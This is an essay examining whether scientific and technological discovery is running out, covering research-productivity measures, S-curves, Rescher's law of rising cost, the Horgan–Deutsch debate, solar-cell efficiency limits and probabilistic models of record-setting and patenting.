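# Whether Innovation Runs Out: The Rarity and Slowing of Breakthroughs, and What They Imply for How Fast One Agent Could Advance

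## What the claim is and how it can be tested

Economists, historians of technology and researchers who study science itself have long argued over whether innovation gets harder over time. Those who think it does believe that most fields of science and technology contain a limited number of worthwhile discoveries, that large advances are rare, and that each new one takes more effort than the last. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, trace part of the current debate to two books. Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) argued that America had used up its easy gains. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* argued that the inventions of the industrial era brought benefits that later inventions would never match.

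*Breakthroughs rare and decreasing*, an essay in the newsletter Splitting Infinity, makes a blunter version of the claim. It describes innovation as mostly trying things in the real world and keeping what works. After enough trials, people find a good way to do the job, adjust it a little, and then turn to something else. The essay's examples include cups, chairs and pens, which hardly anyone needs to research further.

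The question matters for how fast a single agent (one person, firm, state or AI system that advances by its own research) could advance, because rising difficulty reduces what the agent gains from extra effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the world's research effort grew roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Physical trials also take time no matter how quickly anyone thinks, so the data centre full of Nobel laureates described in *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* spends most of its time waiting for results.

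### Four claims that often travel together

People who say that innovation is running out may mean any of four things:

- A field holds a limited number of discoveries.
- Large advances are a small share of all advances.
- Each advance costs more effort than the last.
- Progress as a whole is slowing.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Surveyors who chart an archipelago of 200 islands, at a steady month per island, have a limited number of discoveries to make, but the last island takes them no longer than the first. Breakthroughs can also be rare while their number rises. Suppose that one paper in a thousand is a breakthrough (an advance much larger than the usual step in its field), both today and a century from now. Breakthroughs are then rare but not getting rarer, and a field that publishes ten times as many papers gets ten times as many breakthroughs. The share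 can also fall while the number stays level. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of whether new work displaces what came before, most of which report a decline. In one of them, the share of disruptive papers fell between 1965 and 2020 while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed level.

Rising cost and slowing progress are the easiest pair to confuse, and a line of arithmetic separates them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who found research productivity falling almost everywhere they looked, start from this identity:

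growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is the amount of research people do, and research productivity is the rate of improvement per unit of effort. In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers improve a technology by 2% a year, or 0.02 percentage points each. Some decades later, the field employs 200 researchers and the technology still improves by 2% a year, or 0.01 points each. Research productivity has halved, but progress has not slowed, since the technology still doubles about every 35 years.

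Falling productivity slows progress only when effort grows too slowly to make up for it. If productivity halves again and the field stays at 200 researchers, growth drops to 1%. Progress can also slow with no change in difficulty if a funder dismisses half the staff.

The identity is true by definition, so what it shows depends on how one measures its parts. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD with the same title as their paper. An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, and so does one that spends $80 million when they earn $80,000. The measure includes spending on laboratories and equipment as well as people.

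How to measure growth is more contentious, as Clancy illustrates with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields climbed from about 100 bushels towards 150, that annual gain fell from 1.5% of the yield to 1.0%. Research productivity therefore fell by a third if growth is measured in percentages, but did not fall if it is measured in bushels.

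Bloom and colleagues measure gains in percentages because standard growth models do, and they concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" This matters for reading their result as a statement about discovery, because a team that makes the same gain every year will still show falling research productivity on their definition. Each year it starts from a higher level, so the same gain is a smaller percentage.

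Timing is a separate problem. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many later years. A field that doubled its staff last year would seem to have halved its productivity, because the new researchers' work would not yet have had time to affect growth.

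### Total factor productivity and the question of a slowdown

The usual measure of progress across a whole economy is total factor productivity, the output that the amount of labour and capital used does not account for. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) calculates it by dividing an index of output by an index of combined labour and capital. In 2025, the output of private nonfarm businesses grew by 2.6% and their combined inputs by 1.7%, so their total factor productivity grew by 0.8% (all three figures are rounded).

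Whether this gauge shows a slowdown depends on which years one compares. Cowen and Southwood quote figures showing that American total factor productivity grew by well over 2% a year from 1919 to 1948, about 2% from 1948 to 1973, and about 0.5% from 1973 to 1995, before a burst around the turn of the century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts growth at 0.6% a year in 2007–19 and 1.0% in 2019–25. Output per hour worked, which also rises when firms buy more machinery, has picked up as well. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% in the previous business cycle. So American productivity is growing more slowly than in the middle of the twentieth century but somewhat faster than in the 2010s. The older and newer figures come from different series, so I trust the broad pattern more than the exact rates.

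The answer also depends on whether one counts per person or in total. Cowen and Southwood found that most per-person measures point to a slowdown, while most totals keep rising. World output, for example, went from well below $10 trillion in 1965 to more than $80 trillion by the time they wrote. The total matters to someone waiting for a particular cure, but anyone deciding how many more scientists to hire needs to know the yield per person.

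### Three meanings of "finite"

A field can be finite because it contains a limited number of facts. Geographers, for example, have found every continent, so more funding would not help them find another. Showing that a field is finite in this way requires a complete list of its facts or an argument that the list must end.

The ceiling of a technology is the best performance that physics or mathematics allows on a given measure. For example, an engine that takes in heat at 900 kelvin and gives it off at 300 kelvin can turn at most two-thirds of that heat into work. Engineers may never run out of new engine designs, but none will exceed that fraction at those temperatures. We can test for this kind of limit by calculating it and then measuring how close existing machines come.

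Search can also stop being worthwhile long before either limit is reached. *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* gives the example of titanium, which chemists know many ways to make, though none of the alternatives can compete on cost with the established method. The next experiment is worth running only if its expected gain exceeds its cost, including the opportunity cost of not running experiments in other fields. This kind of exhaustion is reversible, because cheaper experiments or a new use that makes the product more valuable can justify returning to a field that researchers had good reason to leave.

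Falling research productivity fits all three situations, so we can't use it to tell which one holds. It also fits a fourth explanation Clancy raises, that there is no such natural constraint and research institutions have got worse.

Whether innovation in a field seems to run out also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Clancy cites Kressel, who agrees that doubling the number of transistors on a chip has become harder but notes that engineers also improve chips in other ways, such as energy efficiency. Guzey and Rischel, whom Clancy also cites, argue that progress comes mostly from new categories of technology, as when people built cars instead of breeding ever faster horses. Horse breeding may be an exhaustible field, meaning that further search eventually stops producing improvements, even though transport as a whole is not.

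### The S-curve

The standard picture of a technology nearing its ceiling is the S-curve, a path of slow improvement, then fast, then slow again. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, found it the most widely used shape among growth curves. One common form, the logistic curve, is

Y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

where Y is performance at time t, L is the upper limit, a sets the position of the curve in time and b its steepness. With L = 100, a = 99 and b = 0.5, performance starts at 1 and reaches about 11 after five years, 60 after ten, 95 after fifteen and 99.6 after twenty. The first five years multiply performance elevenfold. The last five add 5%.

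The percentage growth rate on this curve equals b(1 − Y/L), which falls from the start, even in the middle years when the absolute gains are largest. A research team of constant size whose output followed an S-curve would therefore show declining research productivity throughout. Near the bottom of the curve, though, Y/L is so small that growth looks exponential, and early data are almost useless for estimating L.

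A flattening curve is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites Christensen's finding that the flattening in data on individual components was specific to particular firms. It also cites Henderson's finding that an apparent levelling-off in optical photolithographic alignment, a technology for printing circuits onto chips, did not last. The economist Joshua Gans treats the S-curve as a range of possible outcomes that depend on how far an entrepreneur explores before exploiting what is already known. Another curve may also take over when one flattens. *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* attributes smooth progress in fields such as chipmaking to the stacking of hundreds of S-curves. The essay still predicts that progress will slow after many of them, but a single flat curve cannot establish that.

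### What researchers measure in place of ideas

Researchers don't measure ideas directly, because ideas have no natural unit. The jet engine might be one idea or several thousand. Bloom and colleagues define an idea, by convention, as whatever raises productivity by a constant percentage. Other researchers also use a proxy that should rise and fall with ideas, and the choice of proxy affects the answer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five measures of research productivity in the literature, which "do not move together".

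Performance is the most concrete stand-in for new ideas, because a bushel of corn or a transistor count means much the same thing in 1980 and 2020. But performance in use depends on more than invention. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay, gives a hypothetical example in which breeders keep producing better seeds but farmers never buy them, perhaps because a new seed is a risk. Yields stall, and an economist who uses yields to measure ideas wrongly concludes that the breeders have run out of ideas.

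Total factor productivity covers the whole economy, including new products, but it mixes many causes. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a US data page, lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources alongside technological change. The measure also misses some inventions. Cowen and Southwood note that a painkiller that gets more people to work is counted as extra labour, and that augmented-reality glasses for surgeons are counted as extra capital. Delays make the measure harder still to interpret, because output gained in 2018 may depend on something people learned in 1983.

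Patents measure invention more directly. Asterisk prefers them because an examiner has checked each one for novelty and because they record an invention even if nobody uses it. But firms patent more when the law makes patenting easier or more lucrative, and a patent can enrich its owner while doing little for anyone else. Raw counts also give a trivial improvement the same weight as the telephone. Some researchers therefore count only "breakthrough" patents, the top 5% by quality score. A fixed percentile of all patents would yield more breakthroughs whenever patenting rose, so any trend depends on how the researchers set the cut-off.

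Citations record which earlier work scientists and inventors acknowledge. They can show that attention has shifted towards older papers. The disruption index is based on whether later authors cite a paper without also citing its sources. Citations do not measure whether a result is true or useful, and citing habits differ between countries and change over time.

Researchers can also track new ideas through the text of papers instead of citations. Milojević, whose work Clancy describes, counts the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles. The number grew from 1900 until about 2005 and then began to fall. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, treat each noun in the abstracts of computer-science papers as an idea once at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years. They count the idea as dead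 after three years below that threshold. Across 7.2 million papers, the stock of living ideas followed S-shaped curves whose upper limit rose with each AI breakthrough. That limit describes vocabulary rather than a physical ceiling. Under this method, a fashionable new label counts as an idea, but a new technical meaning for an old word such as "virus" does not.

Expert judgement comes closest to measuring how much a discovery matters. Collison and Nielsen gave scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which was more important. According to Clancy, the answers show no clear preference for more recent work since the 1940s. Because research effort has grown so much, this suggests that each important discovery now takes more effort. However, the number of prizes is a poor measure of the number of discoveries, because the committees award roughly the same number every year. Cauwels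 and Sornette counted the eminent scientists in two reference works and found that their share of the population peaked around 1950. But recognition can take decades, and their sources end in 2008, so the most recent scientists had little time to become eminent. Large teams also now do much of the work, which leaves fewer individuals for an encyclopedia to list.

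## Arguments that discovery runs out, and arguments that it does not

Measurements of research output can show that discovery has slowed but not that it had to, because badly run institutions could produce the same figures. People who believe that discovery must run out therefore also argue from what discovery is. They draw on four premises:

- Nobody can make the same discovery twice.
- Only a limited number of discoveries matter much.
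- The ones that remain cost more to reach.
- In practical fields, people find a solution so good that further search stops paying.

Few writers accept all four, and a reply that defeats one of them often leaves the others standing.

### Things that people can find only once

Isaac Newton explained the planets, the tides and falling bodies with one law of gravity. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange (1736–1813) reportedly called him the most fortunate of geniuses, because there is only one system of the world to find. The remark comes second-hand from *Joseph Louis Lagrange*, a page of collected quotations that cites F. R. Moulton's 1906 astronomy textbook.

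The physicist Richard Feynman extended the thought to all the fundamental laws. In *Seeking New Laws* (1964), a lecture later printed in *The Character of Physical Law*, he compared finding them to discovering America, which people can do only once. According to Schenck's (2015) notes on the book, he thought the search had to end "in one way or another". Either physicists would learn all the laws, or experiments would become so difficult and expensive that progress would get slower and less interesting.

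The comparison with America suits facts better than theories, because a theory can work well for centuries and then turn out to be an approximation. Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's account of gravity in 1915, although engineers still use Newton's equations for most purposes. Lagrange was therefore wrong that nobody would find a second system of the world. The physicist David Deutsch adds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that the concept of a law of nature was different before Galileo and Newton and may change again. The first premise leads to an end of discovery only if our present theories are final.

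The biologist Gunther Stent thought much of science was close to that point. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), which the Caltech scientists Dickerson and Delbruck each reviewed, he argued that chemistry and biology had, or would soon have, no deep problems left. He considered physics open-ended but limited by expense and by growing uncertainty about what physicists were trying to find out. He considered mathematics open-ended because, by Gödel's theorem, any consistent, explicitly stated set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so mathematicians can always add axioms and prove more. But he doubted that evolution had equipped the human brain for the mathematics to come. He also expected people to lose interest, since hardship drives them to master the world and progress removes the hardship.

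Dickerson complained that Stent was inconsistent in claiming that biology would end because its subject is finite and physics because its subject is infinite. The two claims are compatible, but each needs its own evidence, because the first assumes a limited stock of things to discover and the second assumes rising cost. The evidence for biology did not hold up well. Within ten years of the book's publication, biologists had learned to splice and sequence DNA.

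The best-known version of the argument is *The End of Science* (1996) by the journalist John Horgan. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, Horgan (1997) argues that the greatest obstacle to pure science is its past success. Scientists already know the basic particles and forces, the outline of cosmic history, and evolution by natural selection. He expects this picture to hold up just as well in a thousand years, which leaves researchers to fill in details. He considers most of the questions that still arise either minor, such as exactly when our ancestors began to walk upright, or unanswerable, such as what came before the big bang. He calls speculation about the unanswerable ones "ironic science". His main example is string theory, because an accelerator that could examine strings directly would have to be 1,000 light years around.

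Whether major discoveries are running out depends largely on what counts as major. Horgan calls a theory more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time. By that standard, quantum mechanics and general relativity already rank nearly as high as possible, so hardly any discovery could outrank them. His argument relies heavily on this definition, which also gives a low rank to discoveries that matter a lot to people, such as how to edit genes.

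Horgan also saw limits approaching in applied science. One of his examples was cancer. He noted that American death rates from the disease had stayed roughly flat for fifty years. Those rates have since fallen by about a third from their 1991 peak, partly because fewer people smoke.

### Rescher's law of rising cost

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher accepted that discoveries get more expensive but denied that they run out. In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996), Rescher pictures scientists exploring a space whose dimensions are physical quantities such as temperature, pressure and field strength. People began with everyday conditions, which they could study with their unaided senses, and needed better instruments to move further out and find new phenomena. Each generation of instruments, often about ten times as capable as the last, makes a new set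 of discoveries possible. Once researchers have made the main ones, they need the next generation, which costs more. Some dimensions also have physical limits, such as absolute zero and the speed of light, and Rescher thinks that approaching them gets exponentially harder.

His book *Scientific Progress* (1978) turns this into a formula. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that Rescher started from two observations: first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate, while the resources for science grew exponentially. Suppose that total research effort up to year t is R = R₀e^(gt), where R₀ is the effort at the start and g its growth rate, and that scientists make a first-rate discoveries every year. After t years they have made F = at. Solving the first equation for t and substituting gives

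F = (a/g) · ln(R/R₀)

Each doubling of total effort therefore brings the same number of first-rate discoveries. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with medical research that grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life per decade, so each 3% increase in effort adds 0.6 months. At that rate, total effort doubles in about 23 years, which adds about 14 months of healthy life. Adding another 14 months takes twice as much new research. If funding stayed level, the yearly gain would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

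A logarithm has no maximum, so the formula does not describe a limited stock. Rescher also believed that questions never run out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he held that every answer creates the basis for at least one more. His work on rising costs therefore does not support the claim that discovery will end.

Costs rise more steeply for better results. *Rousseau's law* (Furner, 2002) quotes a rule from *Scientific Progress* that the number of important results is the square root of the total. A field with 10,000 results would have 100 important ones (1%), and a field with a million would have 1,000 (0.1%). The number of first-rate results grows even more slowly, as the logarithm of the total.

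Rescher's derivation has two weaknesses. First, universities, funding and publishing changed over the same decades as effort and discoveries, so the two trends alone cannot establish that discoveries depend on effort in the way he describes. Second, the count of first-rate discoveries may be steady because of how people compile it. If historians choose about the same number of great discoveries from each decade, much as Nobel committees award about the same number of prizes, they will find a steady rate whatever scientists have done.

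Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, using first-rate contributors as a stand-in for first-rate results. The logarithm fitted except in each discipline's early phases, when a square root fitted better. If the number of contributors grows from 100 to 400, the square-root law doubles the number of first-rate ones, while the logarithm raises it by only 30%. The relation between people and results fluctuated strongly, so neither curve would have predicted any particular decade well.

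### Trial, error and settled solutions

*Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* argues that discovery runs out in practical technology. It starts from the view that innovation is mostly trial, and that theory helps people choose what to try but usually comes later. The essay claims that trials eventually stop being worthwhile. This is stronger than the familiar claim about low-hanging fruit, because it means that even looking for the remaining fruit is a waste. The essay predicts that society will settle on particular technologies, and that engineering on Earth may be more or less finished by the end of this century.

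The essay's starting point is too general. Steam engines did come before thermodynamics, but Deutsch gives an example in which theory came first. Before 1945 nobody had seen a nuclear explosion, yet physicists had correctly predicted that one would occur and under what conditions. A reader's comment on Splitting Infinity describes a spectrum from evolution, which relies on huge numbers of blind trials, to a very intelligent designer that might almost always be right the first time. Better theory moves a field toward the designer's end, so each discovery takes less effort and search stays worthwhile for longer, but it does not raise the physical limit.

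Cups are a good everyday example of discovery running out, as long as their purpose stays the same. But a new purpose can lead to a new invention. James Dewar invented the vacuum flask in the 1890s to store liquefied gases, and people soon used it for coffee.

Bread is a weaker example. A Roman would recognise a modern loaf, but perhaps not how British factories make it. Since the 1960s most of them have used the Chorleywood process, which replaces hours of fermentation with a few minutes of intense mixing and lets bakers use lower-protein wheat. Irrigated land produces around 40% of our food, so the essay is also wrong to claim that rain-fed farming provides virtually all of it.

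The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer from hydrogen and nitrogen in the air, has had no serious rival in more than a century. Its development relied on both theory and trial and error. Fritz Haber used thermodynamics to work out which temperatures and pressures would suit the reaction, and chemists at the firm BASF then tested thousands of catalysts. Although the field looked settled once the process was adopted, engineers kept reducing its energy use. Early plants used more than 100 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia, while the best gas-fed plants now use about 28, a reduction of more than 70%. The theoretical minimum is about 20, so further improvements could save less than a third of the energy these plants still use.

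The essay's description of the process as making bread from iron and air leaves out the hydrogen. Most plants get it from natural gas, which releases carbon dioxide. These emissions hardly mattered in 1913, but they now give engineers a reason to look for other sources. The essay allows for such cases when it says that technology will settle unless circumstances change, but this is a large exception because circumstances often change.

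A footnote exempts mathematics from the essay's claim about waiting for results, and mathematicians do not need physical experiments. Noah Smith reports in his newsletter Noahpinion that an OpenAI model recently solved some of the most important open problems in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics. But returns can still diminish in a field that does not have to wait for experiments. Wagner-Döbler found no difference between mathematics and physics in how the number of first-rate contributors grew. This is also a problem for Rescher's explanation, because the cost of instruments can hardly explain the pattern in nineteenth-century mathematics. However, the output of new theorems and formulas showed constant or even increasing returns, so the slowdown appears only when counting just the best work.

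### A ceiling in numbers

The essay's last example is the silicon solar cell, whose maximum efficiency physicists can calculate. Silicon has a band gap of about 1.1 electronvolts, which is the minimum energy a particle of light (a photon) needs to free an electron. Photons with less energy pass through unused, and those with more lose the excess as heat, so a photon with twice the gap energy loses half of it. A material with a narrower gap captures more photons but wastes more of each one's energy. With the best possible band gap, an ideal cell made of one material converts at most about 33.7% of sunlight into electricity. Silicon can reach only about 29.4%, because some of its freed electrons fall back and give their energy to other electrons instead of to the circuit.

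The efficiency of silicon solar cells reached 20% in 1985 and about 25% in 1999, a gain of about five percentage points in 14 years. It rose less than three points in the next 26 years, to the 27.8% that the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced in 2025. This slowdown looks like the top of an S-curve, and in this case the calculated limit of 29.4% confirms it. Silicon cells can gain at most another 1.6 points, which would yield about 6% more electricity from the same sunlight.

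But the limit applies only to cells with one light-absorbing layer. Engineers can put a second material with a wider gap on top of the silicon, so that each layer absorbs the photons it converts most efficiently. In 2025, LONGi announced a two-layer cell with an efficiency of 34.9%, above the limit for any single material. The limit is about 45% for two layers and about 68% for an unlimited number in ordinary sunlight. A reasonable answer to the essay's question of whether anyone needs to look beyond silicon is that they do if area is scarce.

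Solar panels can also improve in ways other than efficiency. During the 2010s, the record efficiency of silicon cells was close to its limit and rose by less than two percentage points, but panel prices fell by roughly 90%.

So we can't infer a limit on technology as a whole from limits on particular technologies. We would also need to know that few technologies are possible or that later ones add less and less. The first is doubtful, since existing ideas can be combined in an enormous number of ways. The second is harder to dismiss. If each new technology added half as much as the one before, the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … would never exceed 2, even if inventions never stopped. If the nth technology added 1/n, the total would grow without limit but ever more slowly, roughly as the logarithm of n, as in Rescher's law. An optimist therefore has to show that new technologies will keep coming and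 that later ones will still be valuable.

### What Michelson and Kelvin said

A popular reply to these arguments is that physicists thought their subject was nearly complete in the 1890s, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. People usually cite Albert Michelson, who measured the speed of light, but his 1894 address at the University of Chicago, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, was more cautious than its reputation suggests. He began by warning that it is "never safe" to rule out future marvels, then said it seemed probable that most of the grand principles were firmly established. He attributed the famous remark that future truths would lie in the sixth decimal place to "an eminent physicist", whom he did not name.

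The bolder statement comes from Michelson's 1903 book *Light Waves and Their Uses*, where he wrote that the more important fundamental laws "have all been discovered" and that new discoveries were very unlikely to replace them. *Michaelson quote*, a post on a physics mailing list, traces the confusion between the two statements to the fourteenth edition of Bartlett's book of quotations, which printed the 1903 words as part of the 1894 speech. The correct date makes Michelson look worse, because by 1903 physicists had found X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Max Planck had introduced the quantum.

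But Michelson was defending precise measurement as the way to make discoveries, not saying that discovery had ended. Lord Rayleigh had recently found argon, a new element in the air, by following up a tiny discrepancy in the weight of nitrogen. Michelson correctly expected more such finds, but he mistakenly thought they would leave the basic laws intact.

Nobody has found in Lord Kelvin's writings the statement attributed to him that there was nothing new to discover in physics. In a 1900 lecture, he described two "clouds" over the physics of heat and light. One was the failure of experiments, including Michelson's, to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. The other was a theory of heat that gave wrong answers for the energy of molecules. Kelvin hoped to resolve both within existing physics, but they turned out to be early signs of relativity and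 quantum theory.

Horgan rejects the story too. In the American Physical Society's *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, he cites the historian Stephen Brush, who called the supposed calm of Victorian physics a myth. He adds that a few centuries of rapid progress are poor grounds for expecting progress forever. Deutsch concedes that earlier failed predictions do not show that Horgan's is false. They do show that experts can misjudge how much remains to be found, but this evidence is selective, because people remember the physicists who were wrong and rarely quote the geographers who correctly said that there were no more continents.

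### The case for open-ended discovery

Deutsch's main argument, which does not depend on past mistakes, is that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Eliason quotes him on this in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*. If a permitted change stayed out of reach however much people knew, that would be a regularity of nature. The regularity would need an explanation, which would amount to a law forbidding the change after all.

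This argument does not remove the limit on silicon cells, because the laws of nature impose that limit. It also does not show how long finding the right knowledge takes or how much it costs.

Deutsch argues that fundamental discoveries remain to be made. The two best theories in physics, quantum theory and general relativity, contradict each other, so at least one of them needs replacing. This conflict is open, whereas physicists in 1894 could mistake the warning signs for minor anomalies. It is a strong reply to the premise that few great discoveries are left.

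Cosmology provides a more direct test. Horgan wrote in 1997 that he would be glad if someone proved him wrong with a discovery as important as the expansion of the universe. The next year, two teams studying distant supernovae found that the expansion is speeding up, when theorists had expected gravity to slow it down. The unknown cause, which physicists call dark energy, affects the whole universe, so it is highly fundamental by Horgan's own definition. He could answer that the leading explanation only restores a term that Einstein once added to his equations and later dropped. The discovery has not yet produced a new theory.

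The two men disagree more about whether we can reach new discoveries than about whether any are left. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, Horgan (2025) blames the stall in physics on a lack of money, because taxpayers are reluctant to pay for giant accelerators and theorists have no new data to guide them. This is Rescher's premise that discoveries become more expensive, and Deutsch's argument does not refute it.

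New instruments are a stronger argument against the view that discovery runs out. City Journal's *The Next Age of Invention* cites the historian Derek Price, who stressed how much science owes to the tools that technology provides. Rescher agrees but expects each new generation of tools to cost more. His account fits particle accelerators, where physicists must reach ever higher energies, but fits other fields less well. Sequencing a human genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later, so geneticists could explore far more on the same budget. Smith expects AI to have a similar effect across science by supplying almost any number of researchers and reading the whole literature for them, though he allows that diminishing returns may eventually come back.

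One reply to the premise about settled solutions is that new goals emerge. Dickerson imagined a Neolithic farm adviser who measured progress by the number of newly domesticated species. After the first goats, cows and beans, the adviser would have seen progress almost stop for thousands of years. But the surplus from farming fed people who did not farm, and some of them developed metalworking and writing. A hunter could hardly have wanted metalworking or writing, let alone predicted them. Dickerson suspected that our measures of progress would look just as narrow in a few centuries.

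The adviser would still have been right about livestock. New goals give inventors other problems to work on, but they do not create more room for improvement in the old field, and not everyone can switch. A company that makes only single-layer silicon solar cells has about 6% left to gain in efficiency, whatever people invent elsewhere.

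## Mathematical models of why large finds become rarer

If innovation mostly means trying things and keeping what works, we can use probability theory to work out how quickly improvements should become rarer. The simplest model treats research as a series of independent draws from a fixed distribution. Each draw is a trial of something, such as a new alloy, whose quality is unknown until someone tests it. A draw counts as an improvement only if it beats every earlier one, since otherwise people keep using the previous best.

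### How often a new best turns up

Suppose a laboratory has tested n alloys for strength. Each of them is equally likely to be the strongest, so the latest one is a new record with probability 1/n. The first alloy is certain to be a record, the second has a chance of 1/2 and the hundredth a chance of 1/100. The expected number of records is the sum of these chances:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

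A thousand draws therefore give about 7.5 records and a million give about 14.4, so the laboratory gets more records from its first thousand alloys than from the next 999,000.

These are averages, and individual results vary widely. The variance formula in *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (2013) gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 records after 1,000 draws, so one laboratory could easily set five records and another ten. Long gaps between records are also normal. After any number of draws, there is an even chance that an equal number of further draws will bring no record, because the best draw overall is equally likely to fall in either half. *Records in a changing world* applies the same reasoning to the past: the record before the latest one is equally likely to have come at any earlier draw. The 1/n rule alone may therefore explain why a field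 has gone longer than ever without a breakthrough.

None of this depends on the shape of the distribution. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023), the economist Charles Jones proved that after K draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the current best is about 1/K, multiplied by a random factor that averages one and reflects how lucky the search has been so far. Because this holds whether or not the distribution has a maximum, we can't tell from a falling rate of records whether a field has a ceiling.

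The 1/n rule also assumes that trials are independent, so nobody learns from earlier ones. This assumption matters more, because a team often modifies last year's design instead of starting afresh. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) describes records in a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random change. Records cluster, because one record makes another more likely at the next step. They are also far more common than in independent draws. A walk of 1,000 steps sets about 36 records on average, and a walk of a million steps sets about 1,100. Better theory could also make records more common. If it raised the average quality of the draws by the same amount each time, the chance of a record would settle at a constant instead of continuing to fall.

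### Three tails

The size of each improvement does depend on the distribution, especially its tail, which contains the rare, very good draws. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) gives a quick estimate of the best of N draws as the quality that only one draw in N exceeds. The table applies this estimate to three distributions.

| Distribution | Share of draws better than x | Typical best of N draws | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
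|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (uniform from 0 to 1) | 1 − x | 1 − 1/N | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Exponential tail | e^(−x) | ln N | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Pareto tail with exponent 2 | x^(−2) | N^(1/2) | 32 | 1,000 |

With the bounded distribution, each record closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling on average, so later records are tiny improvements. The exponential tail has no ceiling, and each record adds the same amount on average, however good the old best was. But records become rarer, so the value of the best find grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws, much like the number of first-rate discoveries in Rescher's law.

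The Pareto tail is much thicker. With an exponent α of 2, a new record is on average twice as good as the old one. Records are just as rare as in the other two cases, but their growing size offsets their rarity. A higher exponent means a thinner tail and slower progress. The best find after N draws grows as N^(1/α), so doubling it takes about a thousand times as many draws when α = 10.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, has an even thinner tail than the exponential. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives an example where the average design has a quality of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. When the best design so far has a quality of 0, half of new trials beat it. When the best has a quality of 1, it takes about six trials to find something better, and at 5 it takes more than three million.

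In the bounded case, the field is strictly exhaustible because no amount of search can get past the ceiling. But search can stop being worthwhile in the other cases too. Suppose another draw is worth the effort only if its expected gain is at least 0.001 units of quality. Researchers should then stop after about 22 draws with the uniform distribution, about 1,000 with the exponential, and about a million with the Pareto.

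Whether a field is worth searching further therefore depends heavily on the part of its tail that nobody has seen. Two fields could have the same exponential distribution, except that in one of them nothing better than 10 exists. After 1,000 draws in the unlimited field, there is only about a 5% chance that researchers have found anything above 10, so the results from the two fields usually look alike. After a million draws, the unlimited field should have produced about 45 finds above 10, which makes the difference clear. Physicists can sometimes calculate a ceiling without searching, as they did for silicon solar cells. Otherwise, researchers have to guess the shape of the tail from the draws they already have.

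### Kortum's model of patents

Economists first used this kind of model to explain why, after the 1950s, the number of patents stayed roughly level while productivity kept growing and American firms employed more and more scientists and engineers. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, proposed that researchers were drawing new production techniques from a fixed distribution and patenting only those that beat the best existing one.

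An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), gives the derivation. The Ith idea for a product is patentable with probability 1/I, so the number of new patents is proportional to this year's research divided by all past research. If researchers have had 10,000 ideas for a product and have another 500 this year, the expected yield is about 0.05 patents. If past and current research both double, the yield is still 0.05. A growing research workforce can therefore produce a constant number of patents, whatever the distribution.

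Steady productivity growth is harder to get because, if the number of patents stays level, each one must raise productivity by a constant percentage on average. Kortum proved that only a Pareto tail produces this result. The growth rate of productivity then equals the growth rate of accumulated research divided by α. If accumulated research grows by 4% a year and α = 4, productivity grows by 1% a year. With an exponential tail, the same research would add a constant amount to productivity each year, so the percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

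Each draw in this model takes the same amount of research time, but the research time needed per patent keeps rising. Firms keep funding research because the economy is growing, so a better technique applies to more output. Kortum notes that if the population (or its stock of skills) stopped growing, eventually nobody would choose to do research and productivity would stop rising. The distribution would still contain better techniques, but finding them would cost more than they were worth.

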